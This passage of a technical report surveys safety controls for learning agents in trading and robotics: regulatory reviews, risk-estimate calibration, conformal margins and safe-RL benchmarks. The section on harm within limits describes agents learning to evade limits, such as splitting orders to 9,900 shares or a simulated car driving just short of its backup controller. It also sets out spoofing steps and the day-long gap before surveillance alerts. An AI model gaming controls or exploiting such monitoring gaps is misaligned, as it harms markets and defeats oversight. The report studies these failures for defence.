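The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on internal servers that blocked any order that failed a check. The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios. The FCA used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

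The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was less positive about pre-trade controls, which it reviewed with national regulators in 2024, following a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". Neither review measured how many harmful orders the controls stopped or missed.

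ESMA's briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader before an order reaches a limit. Traders must not bypass a hard block by splitting an order. The briefing is not binding, but regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

The testing requirements are the difficult part of the guidance for an agent that learns while trading. Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, and ESMA cites retraining a machine-learning component as an example of a change that may require retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. An agent that updates its policy after every trade could therefore drift from the version its firm approved. One solution is to keep the live policy fixed, train a copy on the new data, and test the copy before it replaces the live policy. This slows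 learning, but the firm knows which policy is trading.

The FCA found that firms already introduce algorithms in phases, some with small pilot trades that staff examine closely. The same procedure could limit how much a trading agent loses while exploring.

### Harm within the limits

A limit on the size of each order does not limit the combined effect of many orders. The stock in the square-root example has a daily volume of 10 million shares and a daily volatility of 2%, so an order for 10,000 shares moves its price by about 0.06%. A hundred such orders in the same direction would each pass a 10,000-share limit, but together they amount to a million shares and move the price by about 0.6%.

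A limit on the total over several minutes would catch this, and Rule 15c3-5 covers orders over a short period as well as single orders. But each firm can count only its own orders, so its limits do not prevent herding among agents at different firms. An exchange can still pause trading, as one did during the flash crash of 2010.

RTS 6 also requires firms to adjust their market and credit limits as prices and liquidity change. That adjustment depends on an estimate of price impact, which is likely to be least accurate in a crisis.

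A learning agent may also find ways around a limit without anyone intending it to. If the firm blocks orders above 10,000 shares and the agent earns more by trading quickly, it may learn to send many orders for 9,900. The simulated racing car in Chen and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to drive just short of the point where its backup controller would take over.

Some manipulation breaks no size limit. In spoofing, a trader places orders that it intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose an agent wants to sell 1,000 shares. It first places ten buy orders for 500 shares each, slightly below the market price. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids by 2 cents. The agent sells its shares for an extra $20 and cancels the buy orders. Every order had an acceptable price and size, and the firm had enough capital for all of them.

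Detecting spoofing requires looking at the sequence of orders and cancellations. RTS 6 requires alerts about unexpected trading activity within five seconds. It also requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, but allows those alerts to arrive at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process is partly manual. An agent that discovered spoofing through exploration could therefore repeat it for a whole day before an alert was required.

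Surveillance was also one of the weaker areas in the FCA's review. Some firms had invested too little in it, and some considered market abuse more thoroughly after trading than when they tested their algorithms. Testing for spoofing in advance would require a simulator in which other traders respond to the agent's unfilled orders. In a replay of recorded market data they don't respond, so the agent gains nothing by spoofing.

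The kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated would be harder to detect, because it relies on small orders. A maximum order size cannot prevent it, and anyone monitoring one firm's orders would see only a cautious trader.

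## Testing whether a risk estimate can be relied on

A pre-trade limit compares an order with a fixed number, but most gates for robots rely on a learned estimate, which can be wrong. Researchers test such an estimate by comparing its predictions with what happened in runs they left out of its training.

### How to score an estimate

The detection rate is the share of unsafe runs that the estimate flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since an estimate that flags every run has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

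A useful warning also has to come early enough. If a robot needs 0.8 seconds to back away from a socket, an alarm half a second before the plug jams counts as a detection but comes too late to help. On the USB task, Shithil and Liu found that SEVI, their critic that also checks its own uncertainty, raised the alarm 26% of the way through a run on average, compared with 37% for an ensemble of critics. In a run that lasts the full 12 seconds, that difference is about 1.3 seconds.

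An estimate is calibrated if events that it gives a 10% risk happen about 10% of the time. To check this, researchers group similar predictions and compare each group's average with the observed frequency. Suppose a critic gives 800 runs a risk of 2%, and 5% of them fail. It gives another 200 runs a risk of 30%, and 20% of them fail. The gaps are 3 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is their average, weighted by group size:

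0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044.

A well-calibrated risk estimate can still be useless for deciding whether to allow an action. If 5% of runs are unsafe, a critic that assigns every run a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Good detection doesn't ensure calibration either. In the familiar USB scene, the ensemble detected as many unsafe runs as SEVI, but its calibration error was 0.38, compared with 0.07 for SEVI, so setting the ensemble's threshold at 10% would not have limited the risk to 10%.

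### When unsafe runs are rare

The table applies SEVI's rates on the USB task to 1,000 runs, assuming 5% are unsafe. In the familiar scene, SEVI detected 82% of unsafe runs and cleared 86% of safe ones. In the changed scene, those rates were 57% and 91%.

| | Familiar scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 41 of 50 | about 29 of 50 |
| Unsafe runs missed | 9 | about 21 |
| Safe runs stopped | 133 of 950 | about 86 of 950 |
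| Share of alarms that are correct | 24% | 25% |

Three-quarters of the alarms are false because safe runs are 19 times as common as unsafe ones. In a test with 500 safe and 500 unsafe runs in the familiar scene, 85% of the alarms would be correct, so this problem would be easy to miss. If only 0.5% of runs were unsafe, about 3% of the alarms would be correct. As a robot improves and unsafe runs become rarer, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even if the critic is as accurate as before.

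Whether 133 needless stops are acceptable depends on how disruptive each one is. In SEVI, each stop briefly hands control to the recovery policy. If every alarm called a person instead, that person would come 174 times to deal with 41 unsafe runs.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes 50 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, provided none of them failed.

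Supporting an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 12 seconds each, that is 100 hours of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset the scene. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble later use. If the 30,000 trials come from 30 sessions of 1,000, and the main danger is a condition that lasts a whole session, such as a badly mounted camera, there are only 30 independent chances to encounter it. Even if all 30 sessions are clean, about 10% of future sessions could still be bad.

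Testing is also harder while the agent is learning, because its policy keeps changing. Trials of last week's policy are evidence about this week's policy only if the update did not introduce a new way to fail. This is another reason to keep the live policy fixed while a copy learns.

### Training a model to give honest probabilities

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) made calibration part of a risk model's training. At each step, the system collects 16 possible actions from a general robot policy, a planner and a library of skills. A world model predicts the two seconds after each action, including the chance of a collision. The system ranks the actions by these predictions, and a shield of fixed rules rejects any that would break a limit, such as stopping distance.

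The paper sets out four levels of testing:

1. a survey of 15 earlier systems, which the researchers completed;
2. a test of the risk predictions on simulated data, also completed;
3. a test of whether the actions that the model prefers turn out better than the policy's first choice, which they did not run;
4. a test of the whole system in operation, which they ran in a simulator but not on a real robot.

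In the prediction test, adding a calibration term to the training cut the expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.04 but hardly changed how well the model ranked actions by risk. The model gave a random collision case a higher risk than a random safe case 88% of the time with the term and 87% without it.

The paper also reports that the full model missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for a simpler model. These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers set every method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on one set of data, then measured misses on another. Random guessing should miss about 10% under that procedure, but the paper reports that it missed 88%.

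In the simulator, the researchers ran each version of the system 600 times.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

Most of the safety came from the shield. Adding the learned ranking to it reduced collisions from about 24 to 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The ranking more clearly helped the robot finish tasks and get stuck less often. The system with both parts succeeded significantly more often than the shield alone, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that its 3-point lead over the ranking alone was not significant.

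Leaving out the calibration term lowered success by two points, which is within the margin of error. This is unsurprising because choosing the best of 16 actions requires ranking them well but doesn't require accurate probabilities. Calibration should matter more when a designer sets a threshold such as "ask a person if the risk is above 5%", but the simulator tests did not examine such thresholds.

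### Conformal calibration

A model calibrated on one set of data can be badly calibrated on another. Conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues used to set UNISafe's limit, provides a guarantee for new cases without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution.

Suppose a self-driving car predicts where a pedestrian will walk. Engineers record 99 runs that they did not use to train the predictor, and note the largest error in each. The 95th smallest of these errors is 0.8 metres. If the car allows an extra 0.8 metres around the predicted path, the pedestrian has at least a 95% probability of staying inside that margin on a new run.

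The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and 95 of the 100 places are within the margin.

The 95% is an average over all kinds of runs. If the margin holds on 99% of daytime runs and 59% of runs at dusk, and a tenth of runs are at dusk, the overall figure is still 95%. The guarantee also applies only to the prediction error, so it does not cover hazards that the engineers did not measure.

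Changing the policy breaks exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. The margin determines how the car drives, which affects what pedestrians do. If the 99 runs show pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car, the 0.8-metre margin may be wrong for a car that accelerates.

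Their remedy is to enlarge the margin before each update by the most that the update could change the pedestrian's path:

new margin = measured margin + sensitivity × change in the car's controls.

Suppose changing the car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5, the margin grows from 0.8 metres to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95 metres. After driving with the new plan, the engineers calibrate again, and the margin can shrink if the pedestrians reacted less than the assumed maximum.

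This restores the guarantee if the sensitivity is correct and the first policy is safe. However, nobody can look up a pedestrian's sensitivity. It is another Lipschitz constant, with the same difficulties as in methods that grow a safe set. The method is also slow, because the formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires at least 600 fresh runs for each policy to get 95% coverage with 95% confidence in the calibration. Many reinforcement-learning agents update their policies far more often than once every 600 runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to controllers that use barrier functions.

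Another approach is to reweight the old data. If the new policy turns sharply twice as often as the old one, each recorded sharp turn counts double. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially when many numbers describe each situation. Exploration also produces manoeuvres that the old policy never made, and reweighting can't help with those because there are no records of them to reweight.

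### Harm that the final score hides

Success rates measured after training don't show how many unsafe events occurred during it. In Shithil and Liu's USB experiment, a robot trained with a penalty for violations succeeded on 70% of its final attempts, compared with 71% for a robot with no safety filter. But the penalized robot had 37 unsafe events per training session, while the robot with no filter had 56.

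In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed reporting the cost rate, which is the total safety cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It includes the cost of exploratory actions, which separate test runs may leave out.

The cost rate can hide swings, as Ray and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose the limit is 25 per run. An agent with a cost of 20 in every run has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 40, although the second breaks the limit half the time. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, used a measure that separates them:

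cumulative violation = average excess over the limit during training / limit.

The steady agent scores 0. The other exceeds the limit by 15 in half its runs, so it scores 7.5 / 25 = 0.3.

Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained algorithms on a simulated humanoid that had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS, the only algorithm that stayed within the limit throughout, barely learned the task. These costs were measured in evaluation runs at intervals during training, so they may differ from the costs incurred during exploration.

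### Safety Gym and its successor

Researchers usually compare algorithms on shared sets of tasks, called benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray and colleagues, 2019) was built for agents that have to respect safety constraints while training. In each of its 18 constrained tasks, one of three simulated robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random before every run, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

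In the first tests, PPO with a penalty came close to meeting the cost limit but earned only 24% as much reward as PPO without one. CPO earned 78% as much but exceeded the limit by much more.

Safety Gym depended on software that stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark as *Safety-Gymnasium*, using a maintained physics engine, and added more robots, camera images, multi-agent tasks and tasks with a speed limit. They tested 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used safety benchmark for agents with continuous actions.

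Safety-Gymnasium is still in regular use. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports costs close to zero on the benchmark's speed-limit tasks, measured over 1,500 test runs after training. *SteinGate* (2026) uses the benchmark's navigation tasks and reports the share of runs within the cost limit during the last fifth of training. This share is more informative than an average cost, but it leaves out early training, when agents have usually learned least. *SHAPO* (2026) still uses the original Safety Gym and its cost rate.

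Experiments often use too few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms up to 20 times on each of their own tasks. The 95% margin of error averaged about 90% of the score with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five. Sometimes three runs happened to give similar scores, which made the result look more certain than it was. Many of the robot experiments described earlier used three or five runs per method. CRAX makes repetition faster by running its simulations on graphics processors, and completes in two weeks a set of tests that would take Safety-Gymnasium nearly a year.

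### What the benchmarks leave out

In Safety Gym, a dangerous area is a circle on the floor with no physical effect. When the robot drives through it, a counter goes up and the run continues. The standard sensors also read hazard positions directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot has to recognise hazards first. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents only camera images, none learned a useful policy on five of the eight CRAX tasks, even without a safety constraint.

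The usual test of safety is an average cost below 25 per run, but a method can pass it and still have some very bad runs. *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) therefore also counts runs that cost more than four times the limit. On a car task from another benchmark, Bullet Safety-Gym, 20.8% of an ordinary penalty method's runs exceeded the limit, and most of those (13.2% of all runs) exceeded four times the limit. The paper's own method, which adds warnings from a model that interprets images, made no detectable difference on that task.

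These benchmarks also score only what an agent does, not how accurately it estimates risk. An agent with poor risk estimates can therefore score well if its policy happens to avoid the hazards. FailureBench comes closer to practical needs by counting failures that would require human intervention, but it does not test calibration either, and none of these benchmarks includes a market.

### Paying for failures

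Training a risk predictor requires examples of failure, and testing it requires additional ones. These examples have to come from staged failures, simulations or failures in real use.

The less often a robot fails, the more runs it takes to collect enough failures to test its safety critic, even when each failure does little damage. Shithil and Liu needed 50 failures for SEVI's thresholds. Collecting that many takes about 1,000 runs if 5% of runs fail, and about 50,000 if 0.1% fail.

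Staging failures is faster. For the recovery policy, a person steered the robot back from near-failure 200 times on the USB task. But people stage only the failures they can think of, and may approach them differently from a learning agent. A critic could detect every staged jam but miss one that begins with an unusual grip.

Zhong and colleagues collected failures by running a deliberately under-trained policy in a simulator, where about 12% of the examples were positive. When they left the failed runs out of training, success fell by 4 points and collisions rose by 3. An under-trained policy takes little effort to run, but its clumsy mistakes may not resemble the rarer mistakes of a good policy.

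Another option is to use the few recorded violations more efficiently. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this problem on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This approach can reduce the number of failures needed for training, but measuring the detection rate still requires real failures. If a critic detects 41 of 50 unsafe runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 69% to 90%. Those 50 runs must also be separate from the ones used to train the critic or set its threshold, or the result will be too favourable.

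### Backtests and the next crisis

Trading firms cannot stage a market crash to test an agent, so they rely on backtests, which calculate how a strategy would have performed on past data. Market replay is a detailed form of backtest.

Ten years of data contain about 2,500 trading days, so the worst 1% is 25 days. Bad days tend to cluster, and if 20 of the 25 belong to two crises, an estimate of CVaR at 1% depends mostly on those two events. An agent that did well in both may have learned how those particular crises unfolded, but the next could start in a different market or move at a different speed.

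Choosing the best of many strategies makes the results look better still. Suppose a firm tests 100 independent strategies whose true expected return is zero. By luck alone, their average annual returns over the test period vary with a standard deviation of 4%. The best will show a return of about 10% a year. Choosing the strategy with the smallest past loss makes the risk estimate too low in the same way, because some strategies will by chance have been out of the market on the worst day.

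Hoque and colleagues list this overfitting among the main problems for trading agents, along with survivorship bias, which arises when the data omit companies that failed. Suppose 95 of 100 companies returned 8% and the other five went bankrupt, wiping out their shareholders. The average return was 2.6%, but a backtest that includes only the surviving companies gives 8%.

A firm can reduce these biases by including failed companies in its data, recording how many strategies it tried, and keeping the most recent data for a single final test. If it tests 50 agents on that final period and keeps the best, the test is no longer an independent check because it was used to choose the agent. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a firm has taken these precautions, since firms rarely publish their strategies or trading results.

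Live trading provides new data, but only at the pace of the market. To support a claim that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ruinous loss on any day, a firm would need about 30,000 trading days without such a loss, or about 119 years. The agent and the market would also have to stay the same throughout.
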